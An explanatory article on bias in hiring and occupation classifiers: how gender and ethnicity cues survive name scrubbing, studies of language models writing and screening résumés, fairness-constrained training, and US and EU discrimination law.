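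| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing the features largely corrected this, and worked much better than removing the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. This is impressive because the retraining used the original male professors and female nurses, so gender still predicted occupation in the training data. When Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier after LEACE, much of the gender gap came back. The two tests are too different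 to compare directly, but SHIFT seems to have removed most of the gender information this classifier could use.

SHIFT needs no gender labels, but someone must decide which features are relevant. A feature for women's health, for example, could be evidence of a nurse's specialty or gender. The test covered only two occupations and used Pythia-70M, a tiny language model with 70 million parameters. Using SHIFT on a larger model requires sparse autoencoders for that model, which are expensive to train.

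The dictionary may also be incomplete. In Marks and colleagues' test, the autoencoders did not capture between 1 and 15 per cent of the variation in the model's vectors. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which develops specialised autoencoders for rare concepts, applies the same analysis to a Bias in Bios classifier built on Pythia-70M, once with a general-purpose dictionary and once with a specialised one. A more complete dictionary would make SHIFT more thorough, because people can remove only the features it contains.

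## The cues that remain when names are gone

A text about a person usually signals gender or ethnicity in many places, which researchers call redundant encoding. A sport, a charity, a language or a turn of phrase may each be only slightly more common in one group, but a program can combine them. Deleting the name leaves these other cues in the text, which is why programs could still guess gender from scrubbed biographies about two times in three.

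### Ten weak cues

Suppose that a biography can contain ten cues, each 1.5 times as common in women's biographies as in men's. One such cue is poor evidence. A reader who starts with even odds and finds it should think the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the person is a woman, a probability of 60 per cent. If the cues are independent, which means that among people of the same gender one cue makes the others no more or less likely, the reader can multiply their effects:

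odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀.

Each r is how many times more common that cue is among women than among men. With all ten cues present, the odds that the person is a woman are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. Deleting three of the ten would still leave odds of 17 to 1.

Few biographies contain all ten cues, and a missing cue is evidence in the other direction. If each cue appears in 30 per cent of women's biographies and 20 per cent of men's, a missing cue multiplies the odds that the subject is a woman by 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. The best rule is to guess "woman" when at least three of the ten cues are present, which is right 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the bag-of-words classifier was on scrubbed biographies. With a hundred such cues, the best rule would be right 88 per cent of the time.

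Real cues provide less evidence than this because they are correlated. Someone who mentions a women's professional network is more likely to mention an award for women too, so the second phrase adds little information. If the ten cues were really five pairs that always appeared together, the odds would be 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, instead of 58 to 1. But a long biography has hundreds of words, and even heavily correlated cues can be informative when there are enough of them.

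### Planted cues in Singaporean résumés

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how such cues affect hiring. They collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a résumé for each. The résumés had a placeholder instead of a name. They also had small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that adding details could raise a résumé's score as well as lower it.

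The researchers added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of it for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women), leaving the qualifications and work history unchanged. With the original, this made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total. In one version, a Chinese man speaks English and Mandarin, leads the hardware team of a robotics club and builds his own computers. In another, a Malay woman speaks English and Malay, belongs to an art club and enjoys sewing and henna art.

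Language models could nearly always tell the groups apart. Their F1 scores, averaged over the groups, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, although these ranges seem to come from only a few of the study's 18 models. Tan and colleagues removed the cues one kind at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash in reverse order, starting with the résumé without any of the cues.

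| Cues on the résumé | F1 for gender | F1 for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.130 |
| Languages | 0.474 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| All four | 0.980 | 0.972 |

The gender scores rise step by step, much as in the calculation with ten cues. Together, the cues were almost enough to identify gender, although no single kind was enough alone.

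Ethnicity looks different because the languages line alone was enough to reveal it. Every Chinese version listed Mandarin, every Malay version Malay and every Indian version Tamil. Tan and colleagues always removed the languages last, after they had removed other cues such as volunteering at a mosque and classical Indian dance. The fall from 0.972 to 0.130 therefore shows that languages are sufficient to reveal ethnicity, but not that deleting them would hide it if the other cues remained.

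People recognised the cues as easily as the models did. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore each looked at five résumés, and with all the cues visible they identified gender with an F1 of 0.96 and ethnicity with an F1 of 1.00. A human recruiter can therefore usually tell an applicant's gender and ethnicity from a nameless résumé of this kind.

### Effects on the shortlist

All 18 models, which date from 2025, then acted as recruiters. In the first test, they compared each résumé with the version that lacked the extra section. If the additions were irrelevant, the longer résumé should have won half the time, counting a tie as half a win. For occupations with a fairly even gender balance, the Chinese versions won 64.8 per cent of the time, the Caucasian ones 60.8 per cent, the Malay ones 59.3 per cent and the Indian ones 58.0 per cent. Listing hobbies and languages evidently helped every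 group, but some more than others.

In the second test, the models scored every résumé from 1 to 100. A group made the shortlist for a job if at least one of its five résumés got the highest score. A model that ignored the additions would give all 41 résumés the same score and shortlist every group for every job. The average group made the shortlist for about 30 per cent of the jobs, and the gap between the groups shortlisted most and least often averaged 6.3 percentage points. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, and Malay women ranked last.

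The shortlist magnifies small differences in score, since a résumé one point below the best is as unsuccessful as one twenty points below. Mistral Small 3.2 shortlisted the average group for 67.2 per cent of jobs, with a gap of 8.5 points between the best and worst groups. Qwen3 8B had a gap of 3.6 points, which was larger relative to its average of 11.1 per cent.

Changing the instructions did little to help. Asking for a brief explanation before the verdict made some models fairer and others less fair. When Tan and colleagues added the sentence "Identical candidates should receive identical scores" to the instructions for four smaller models, the average gap fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

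Tan and colleagues present these figures as a measure of how vulnerable the models are to conspicuous cues. The figures don't measure how much discrimination nameless applicants face in Singapore, because the researchers planted the cues and chose them from common stereotypes. A real résumé may contain one such cue or none, and the stereotypes are unreliable, since many Chinese women join robotics clubs. The results do show that a model can treat nameless applicants differently because of a few lines at the end of a résumé.

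### Traces left by the model that wrote the text

A language model that writes or polishes a résumé can add cues of its own. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) showed this in German in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Several models turned each of the 1,200 combinations into a résumé. Since every profile appeared under every name, any systematic difference between the résumés for women and men had to come from the model.

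The researchers then anonymised the results by deleting names and personal details and replacing feminine job titles with a common form, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They merged pairs such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau* (salesman and saleswoman) into one neutral term. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the gender and ethnicity of the deleted name from word frequencies alone. They tested it on held-out profiles and repeated this 30 times with different splits. Random guessing would be right half the time.

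| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.7% | 56.6% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed only about five words on average. The most reliable was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which appeared more often in the résumés for women. In those for men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* ("skilled man"), and Gemini tended to use *Profi*, short for "professional". The models probably avoided *Fachmann* for women and chose the neutral word over the feminine *Fachfrau*. The anonymisation merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the choice of word still indicated the person's gender.

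It would be hard to anticipate this by looking for stereotypes. A careful employer might well recommend *Fachkraft* because it is neutral. Leininger and colleagues also compared the résumés against established lists of assertive and caring words, and found no consistent difference between women and men across the models. An employer who learned about *Fachkraft* could merge it with the other two words, but would then have to search for the next such pair.

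The low figures for ethnicity are compatible with the results from Singapore. Tan and colleagues gave the groups different languages and hobbies, while Leininger and colleagues gave German and Turkish names the same profiles. The German study therefore measures only differences that the models added. Real applicants with Turkish parents may well list Turkish among their languages, and a classifier could use that.

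Leininger and colleagues stress that a screening program can recover someone's gender without discriminating, since discrimination depends on how the program uses the information. They also doubt that findings from English carry over to languages with grammatical gender. *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2022) examined ways of removing gender from English résumés, and Leininger and colleagues cite it as evidence that such processing can reduce the information available to a screening program. A simpler precaution for applicants who use a language model to write a résumé is to leave their name out of the prompt and add it afterwards, so that the model is less likely to choose words by gender.

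### A larger experiment in English

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, found similar traces in English. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the gender in each prompt was assigned at random. After direct references to gender were removed, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81 per cent of the time. This is close to the figure for GPT-4o-mini in German, so such traces evidently do not require grammatical gender.

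Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, reports a preregistered experiment in which models were randomly told that the job seeker was a woman, that he was a man, or nothing about gender. In real biographies, a program might guess gender partly from real differences between women's and men's careers. The random assignment matters for interpreting the 81 per cent because these résumés had no real careers behind them, and the prompts differed only in what they said about gender.

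More detailed prompts reduced some of the differences. Given specific information about education and experience, the models had less to invent and apparently relied less on stereotypes. This suggests the traces will be weaker when a model edits an existing résumé than when it writes one from a job title, although traces were strong in the German study even with detailed profiles.

The models also screened applications, and the average gap between women and men was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models marked down women in occupations where few women work and men in occupations where few men work, so the two effects cancelled out. He thinks this may be why earlier audits contradicted one another. Similarly, in Bias in Bios, the minority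 gender in an occupation tended to have the lower true positive rate.

Carrasco Farré describes the effects as small. In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was about 2.7 per cent. However, where fewer than a tenth of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent. He recommends auditing each occupation separately, for the same reason that Romanov and colleagues squared their gaps before averaging them.

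The screening results also varied between models and with how the prompt conveyed gender, since a name and an explicit statement did not always have the same effect. Leftover wording therefore need not be the only cause of the gaps. The salary audit by Keita and colleagues remains the best evidence that wording can matter on its own.

### Cues that have nothing to do with the job

An occupation classifier can learn to use a proxy without ever having to work out anyone's gender. Suppose that 3 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men mention softball in their biographies, whatever their occupation. Given the shares of women among the nurses and surgeons in Bias in Bios, softball would then appear in

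0.909 × 3% + 0.091 × 1% = 2.8%

of the nurses' biographies, and in

0.146 × 3% + 0.854 × 1% = 1.3%

of the surgeons'. A classifier without names or pronouns learns that softball makes "nurse" 2.2 times as likely relative to "surgeon". Yet among women it makes no difference at all, and neither does it among men. The whole effect comes from gender, and it also counts against a male surgeon who plays softball.

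Leininger and colleagues mention a real case of this kind. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program after discovering that it disadvantaged women. The program had learned from records in which most successful applicants were men, and it marked down terms and experiences more common among women.

The softball example suggests testing a cue's relevance by checking whether it still distinguishes the occupations among people of the same gender. Unlike "softball", "surgery" passes this test. The test is useful, but irrelevant cues can also pass, so someone still has to judge how a cue relates to the work. If surgeons of both genders play more golf than nurses because they earn more, "golf" passes even though it has nothing to do with operating on people. A classifier that relied on it would do worse for surgeons from poorer backgrounds.

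Whether it is reasonable to use a cue depends on the task. An occupation classifier has no good reason to treat a career break to raise children as a cue, because it doesn't help to distinguish a surgeon from a teacher, but an employer filling a surgical post can reasonably ask how recently a candidate has operated. Speaking Mandarin is direct evidence that someone is an interpreter. It doesn't help a classifier identify nurses, but a hospital with many Mandarin-speaking patients has good reason to prefer a nurse who speaks it.

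A robotics club might indicate technical ability as well as gender, so Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with résumés that differed from the original only in the line about languages, for jobs that did not require any particular language. The version listing Chinese won most often in all four models they tested. The gap between the highest and lowest win rates ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini.

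This rules out the hobbies and activities as an explanation, but relevance to the job could still explain some of the gap. About three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so Mandarin could be useful to a customer service manager even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. It is harder to see how it would help a software engineer. The Chinese versions also did best on average in all three categories of job (mostly men, mostly women and mixed), so usefulness at work is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

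### A surgeon at a women's health clinic

Some cues are both relevant to a person's occupation and a proxy for gender. Suppose a surgeon's biography mentions her work at a women's health clinic. This is legitimate information about her patients and specialism. It may also make a classifier less likely to label her a surgeon, partly because such clinics employ many nurses and partly because more women than men work there.

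In a hypothetical example, 5 per cent of female surgeons and 10 per cent of female nurses mention such a clinic, compared with 2 per cent of male surgeons and 4 per cent of male nurses. Within each gender, the phrase is twice as common among nurses, so it is real evidence for "nurse". But a classifier that cannot see gender compares all nurses with all surgeons. With the gender shares in Bias in Bios, 9.5 per cent of nurses and 2.4 per cent of surgeons mention a clinic, a factor of 3.9. The phrase therefore counts against a surgeon almost twice as much as it should.

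The classifier should give the phrase some weight, but less than it does now. Deleting the phrase would discard the legitimate factor of 2 along with the rest, and might remove the only description of what she does. Leaving it in place lets the classifier penalise her for working in a field with many women. The only way to find the right weight is to compare people of the same gender, which requires gender labels or some substitute for them during training.

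Even the right weight would not equalise the true positive rates. More female than male surgeons mention a clinic in this example, so more women would lose points for it. Someone who cares about equal opportunity would consider this unfair, while someone who only wants the classifier to ignore irrelevant cues would accept it. Further measurement will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what fairness requires.

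In practice, a classifier that interprets the text better may reduce the conflict. A bag-of-words classifier registers only that "women", "health" and "clinic" are present. A language model can distinguish a biography that says "she operates on patients at a women's health clinic" from one that says "she cares for patients" there. If the biography says that she operates, the clinic should hardly matter to the prediction. Short or vague biographies are harder because they contain little other evidence.

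The same reasoning applies to specialisms in general. If female surgeons are more likely than male surgeons to treat children, the word "paediatric" will signal gender, but an employer looking for paediatric surgeons needs that word. The employer can delete a hobby without losing anything, whereas deleting a specialism makes it harder to find the right people, many of whom may be women.

### Splitting a gap by its causes

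*PopResume* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits disparities in the treatment of résumés by causal path, the chain of causes that connects a protected attribute to the result. For example, gender might affect a score through qualifications or through hobbies, and an employer could consider the first path acceptable but not the second.

A small example shows how such a split works. Suppose that a screening program adds 2 points for each year of experience and 5 points for an interest in robotics. Men have 10 years of experience on average and women have 9. Robotics appears on 40 per cent of men's résumés and 10 per cent of women's. The gap between their average scores is

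2 × (10 − 9) + 5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points.

Two points of the gap come from experience and 1.5 from the robotics hobby. Deleting the names would change nothing, because the program never used them. Deleting the hobby would leave a gap of 2 points. In a more complicated program, robotics might count for more when a candidate is experienced, and each factor's share of the gap would then depend on which was changed first. One way to handle this is to average over both orders, as Keita and colleagues did for headers and wording.

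A path labelled "qualifications" can still be unfair. Women may have a year less experience because employers promoted them later or refused to hire them. A program can also give a relevant qualification too much weight. If it gives 2 points for a year of experience that justifies only 1, half of the gap from experience is unjustified.

Sorting features by hand is even harder when they aren't words. Pymetrics, for example, is known for assessing job applicants with short computer games, and few people could tell by looking at a pattern of clicks whether it is relevant to a job. Redundant encoding would predict a racial gap in game scores, since education and familiarity with computers could affect how people play. But such a gap would not prove that proxies were responsible unless the scoring excluded names and all other direct identifiers.

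An alternative is to judge the decisions by outcomes instead of sorting the features. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, whose main example is policing, measures disparities after adjusting for risk, which it estimates from recorded outcomes. In hiring, the equivalent of risk would be a candidate's likely productivity. According to the study, a language model's recommendations are not guaranteed to match valid estimates of productivity, so large disparities could remain among equally promising candidates.

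This method needs a record of the outcome, which employers rarely have for applicants they reject. Occupation classifiers are easier to audit in this respect because the dataset records each person's occupation, whether or not the classifier predicted it correctly.

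## Is it fair and lawful to use names in training but not in use?

Hobbies, specialties and turns of phrase can reveal gender in a text without a name, so an engineer who wants to close the remaining gaps needs some information about groups during training. Romanov and colleagues get it from names. Their methods, CluCL and CoCL, use names to shape a classifier's weights, but the finished classifier doesn't need them. Chouldechova, who worked on that paper, had already criticised methods of this general kind with Lipton and McAuley in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017).

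### The case for names in training

Many employers have no record of applicants' race or gender, and those that do may not be allowed to use it, even to reduce bias. But almost every collection of biographies or job applications contains names, and name embeddings carry information about gender, ethnicity and age. A training penalty based on names can therefore reduce a classifier's reliance on all three. The engineer discards the names after training, so the finished classifier has no access to anyone's name or protected attributes. It makes the same prediction for any two people whose text is the same apart from their names, so it arguably treats nobody differently because of their group.

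CoCL does not remove names from biographies, so the finished classifier still has access to them unless the employer removes them, which is easy to do. Even then, it is doubtful that withholding a protected attribute is enough to keep a classifier from treating people differently by group.

The argument is strongest for people with ambiguous names. An employer who guessed gender from names while using the classifier would probably not recognise that Alex is a woman. CoCL instead uses names such as Nancy and Neil during training to change the weights of ordinary words. Those weights also apply to Alex's biography, so nobody has to guess her gender. However, she benefits only to the extent that her biography resembles those of women with recognisable names.

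### Treatment parity and impact parity

Lipton and colleagues use the term disparate learning process (DLP) for a method that uses a protected attribute in training but withholds it from the finished classifier. The covariance limit by Zafar and colleagues is an example. DLPs try to achieve both treatment parity, which means that the classifier does not take the attribute as an input, and impact parity, which means that it selects similar shares of each group.

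Lipton and colleagues chose these terms to distinguish the technical conditions from the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. A rule that doesn't use race can still be disparate treatment in law if someone chose it as a proxy for race. They give the example of literacy tests for voters.

The difference is clearest when the other features reveal gender completely. If x is the text and z the person's gender, there is then some calculation g for which z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses gender openly can be rewritten as

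f(x, g(x)),

which uses only the text. A sufficiently powerful DLP could therefore apply a lower cutoff to women without ever receiving their gender. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a rule deserves as much legal suspicion as the original. Scrubbed biographies reveal gender only partly, and this creates a different problem.

### Why separate cutoffs are more accurate

For yes-or-no decisions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to reach a given parity of selection rates is to use a separate cutoff for each group. Let p(x, z) be the probability that "yes" is the right answer for a person with features x in group z. The best rule answers "yes" whenever

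p(x, z) ≥ t(z),

where the cutoff t depends only on the group.

Suppose a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone selects too few women. For a woman with probability p of being in the occupation, "no" is correct with probability 1 − p and "yes" with probability p. Changing her answer from "no" to "yes" therefore loses (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p correct predictions on average, which is 0.1 for a woman at 0.45 and 0.8 for a woman at 0.1. Selecting more women loses the least accuracy if we take those just below the cutoff, which is the same as lowering the cutoff for women. Likewise, selecting fewer men loses the least accuracy if we drop those just above 0.5.

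A DLP cannot do this because it has no access to gender when it is in use. It has to favour people whose other features are more common among women. Some of them are men, and some are women with much lower probabilities than others it passes over. A DLP with the same selection rates as the separate cutoffs is therefore at best equally accurate.

Separate cutoffs also never put a less qualified woman ahead of a more qualified one, and an engineer can set them so that no woman loses a place. But the proof assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from small or unrepresentative datasets may not deliver the full benefit.

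### The short-haired applicant

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 invented job applicants. The employer had hired on work experience alone. By their formula, someone with 9 years had about a 5 per cent chance of being hired, and someone with 12 years a 99 per cent chance. Women had 5 years on average and men 11, so the employer had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which had not affected hiring. Women had longer hair on average.

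A classifier trained on these data with the method of Zafar and colleagues nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It accepted some men with too little experience because their hair was long. It also rejected several of the best-qualified women because their hair was short, although they had more than 12 years of experience and the employer would have hired them under the old practice.

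Employers have no good reason to record hair length, so the researchers also used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, which had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To simulate past discrimination, they relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features gave only weak clues to gender. A computer program using them to rank women above men placed the woman higher in 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

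The DLP changed the decision for 43 applicants in the test half from "admit" to "reject", and five of them were women whose other features were more typical of men. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent of the men's rate. Separate cutoffs did only slightly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3 per cent. More importantly, the DLP could not raise the ratio any further, while separate cutoffs raised it to almost 100 per cent and lost less than one more point of accuracy.

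The next table shows results on five public datasets. Each figure is the rate at which the classifier predicted the outcome for women as a percentage of the rate for men, or the rate for married people as a percentage of the rate for unmarried people. A figure of 100 means parity. The cutoffs were set to match the DLP's accuracy.

| Predicted outcome | Groups | Ordinary training | DLP | Separate cutoffs |
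|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Women, men | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Subscribing to a bank product | Married, unmarried | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit card default | Women, men | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaving | Married, unmarried | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaving | Married, unmarried | 49 | 84 | 100 |

Separate cutoffs came much closer to parity in four of the five cases. The exception was the bank product, where the DLP reached parity on its own. On the credit data, the DLP lost eight points of accuracy and ended slightly further from parity, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to the approximations in this method. The theorem applies to every DLP, but these differences may be larger or smaller with other DLPs.

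### How far the criticism applies to CluCL and CoCL

CluCL and CoCL are DLPs except that they use names instead of a protected attribute. This difference matters less than it seems, because a penalty on names still rewards a classifier for favouring features that are common among people with women's names. The classifier can find those features only in the rest of the text, just as the classifier in the hiring example could use only experience and hair length.

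A more important difference is their objective. Lipton and colleagues analyse selection rates, and they say their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. However, they also cover equal false positive rates, for which separate cutoffs are again the most accurate solution. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns the false positive rate into the share of true cases that the classifier misses, so separate cutoffs must also be the most accurate way to equalise true positive rates (TPRs) in a yes-or-no task. This result does not automatically extend to 28 occupations or to penalties on average probabilities.

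Even so, equalising TPRs usually creates much less pressure to reward long hair. Under the formula in the hiring example, a person with 10.2 years of experience has an even chance of being hired. A cutoff at that point would select about 14 per cent of the women and 53 per cent of the men. To equalise these rates, a classifier has to close a gap of 39 points, almost all of which reflects experience. But the same cutoff would select about 89 per cent of the women whom the employer had hired and 95 per cent of the men it had hired, a gap of only 6 points. CluCL and CoCL compare people with the same true occupation, so they would push much less strongly towards irrelevant features.

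The penalty can still change how the classifier weighs other evidence, though. Suppose that many male surgeons and few female ones mention service in the navy. Reducing the weight of "navy" as evidence for "surgeon" lowers the men's average probability more than the women's, which reduces the penalty. A female surgeon who served in the navy may then fall below the cutoff, like the short-haired applicant. Cheng and colleagues found in *Social Norm Bias* that CoCL still favoured people who fitted the gender norms of their occupation. This shows that differences within each gender can remain despite the penalty, but not that the penalty caused them.

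On Bias in Bios, any such harm was probably small, because the penalties changed the gender gap by less than a point. An engineer can check by counting the women who were classified correctly before the penalties were added but not after.

### Choosing between nearly equal models

Romanov and colleagues respond to the claim that DLPs sacrifice accuracy by suggesting that fairness constraints are particularly useful when many different classifiers perform almost equally well. Ordinary training picks one of these without regard to its gaps, and a penalty can steer training towards one with smaller gaps. The results on biographies are consistent with this, since neither scrubbing nor the penalties reduced accuracy much. The theorem about separate cutoffs applies to the best possible classifier, and one trained on limited data may fall some way short of that.

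Two classifiers that each classify 80 per cent of people correctly may disagree about as many as 40 per cent of them, so the choice between them determines which surgeons a recruiter finds. But a surgeon whom the chosen classifier misses had no special claim to the other one, which would have missed somebody else. Repeating the training with a different random start can also change who is missed. The surgeon has a better complaint if the classifier missed her because of something irrelevant, such as her time in the navy. An engineer who uses this argument to defend the choice should therefore inspect the weights as well as the accuracy.

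The other reply is that separate cutoffs may be unavailable in practice. Applying them requires knowing each person's gender or race, which an employer may not know. They may also be illegal. Title VII, the main American law on employment discrimination, has since 1991 forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A program that labels occupations may not count as such a test, but an employer who used separate cutoffs would be taking a considerable risk. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of using a protected attribute openly is debated. Their theorem shows what is lost by ignoring the attribute, and a society may decide to accept that loss.

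### Incentives for applicants and engineers

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, extend the criticism to the effects of a DLP once it is in use. In the admissions example, a DLP can favour applicants interested in human-computer interaction, a field with relatively many women, over those interested in machine learning. This puts women interested in machine learning at a disadvantage, although that field has a greater shortage of women. If applicants notice, women have a reason to choose fields where they are already well represented, which would strengthen the pattern the DLP was meant to correct.

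This is a prediction about applicants' behaviour rather than a measurement. Occupation classifiers probably create a weaker incentive, since few surgeons would choose a specialty to suit a search tool. But the tool could still be better at finding female paediatric surgeons than female heart surgeons, and recruiters would then be more likely to approach the paediatric surgeons.

A DLP also gives engineers an incentive to collect data they don't otherwise need. Lipton and colleagues point out that a DLP works better when the data contain more features that predict gender, even if those features don't help predict the outcome. An engineer could therefore improve the parity figures by collecting more information about people's hobbies.

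Fazelpour and Lipton also object to treating a parity figure as proof of fairness, since it doesn't show why a disparity exists or who is responsible for it. They cite Pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with computer games, which used demographic parity alone to call its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". An employer could make a similarly empty claim about a classifier trained with CoCL. Finding out why the classifier misses female surgeons would be more useful. If their biographies mention teaching more, for example, the solution may be a classifier that handles such biographies better.

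### The law in the United States

Title VII forbids employers, employment agencies and unions to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact liability covers neutral practices that disadvantage one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer's education and test requirements had little to do with the job, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

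In a disparate impact claim, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The statute has not changed since 2025, but federal enforcement has. Executive Order 14281 aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to a letter from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact.

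In June 2026 the Justice Department went further with an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, a practice needs only a rational connection to a valid business purpose, the worker must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and any alternative must serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

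The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact. Ogletree Deakins, also a law firm, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce this part of Title VII. The EEOC has started to withdraw its own guidance. In the summer of 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, but this does not reverse the Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) explains. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on selection procedures for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

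Deleting names is the safest method under this approach. The Office of Legal Counsel lists blind auditions among the practices it presumes to be related to the job. Deletion also matters for the third step of a disparate impact claim, where a worker can point to an equally effective alternative that the employer refused. Scrubbing could be that alternative if it narrows a gap without reducing accuracy, as it did on Bias in Bios.

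CoCL is harder to judge, and no court seems to have ruled on anything like it. In its favour, the finished classifier receives no protected attribute, and the penalty is meant to make it recognise people in the same occupation equally well. The penalty also takes effect before anyone is assessed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), by contrast, New Haven discarded a promotion test after white firefighters had done better on it, and the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII. Lipton and colleagues think that DLPs fit that ruling well, because they resemble designing a fair test in advance.

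The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. It regards even neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance, and it argues that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally. Under this view, an employer who strengthened the penalty until the search results contained enough non-white candidates would be vulnerable to a discrimination claim, but an employer who used it to reduce errors caused by names would have a better defence. That defence would be weaker if the penalty worked by making the classifier worse at recognising men's occupations, since each man affected could complain.

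### The law in the European Union

European law addresses the data needed for bias correction more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to some categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and gender are not on the list, as the notes to the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* show. An employer therefore needs a special exception to use ethnicity labels for INLP or a TPR audit, but not to use gender labels, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them.

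Article 4a is that exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, added it to the AI Act. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a keeps this permission and extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. An employer that buys a classifier can therefore test it with ethnicity data, which the AI Act previously allowed only the provider to do.

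The conditions are strict. The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient for the purpose. It must secure the sensitive data, limit access to them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked for narrow limits of this kind in January 2026. Article 4a does not require organisations to look for bias outside high-risk systems.

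The rules for high-risk systems require providers to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. They cover AI used in employment, which would probably include a classifier that recruiters use to find candidates. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private recruiter could therefore keep using an old classifier indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, though discrimination law would still apply.

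### Ethnicity inferred from names

It is unclear whether CoCL processes data on ethnic origin. Storing names alone cannot count as processing such data, or every address book would contain sensitive data. Guessing each applicant's ethnicity from a name and recording the result probably does count, even when the guess is wrong, because the purpose is to place people in ethnic groups. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of sensitive data in case C-184/20, holding that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can fall under the rules on sensitive data because it may indirectly reveal the person's sexual orientation.

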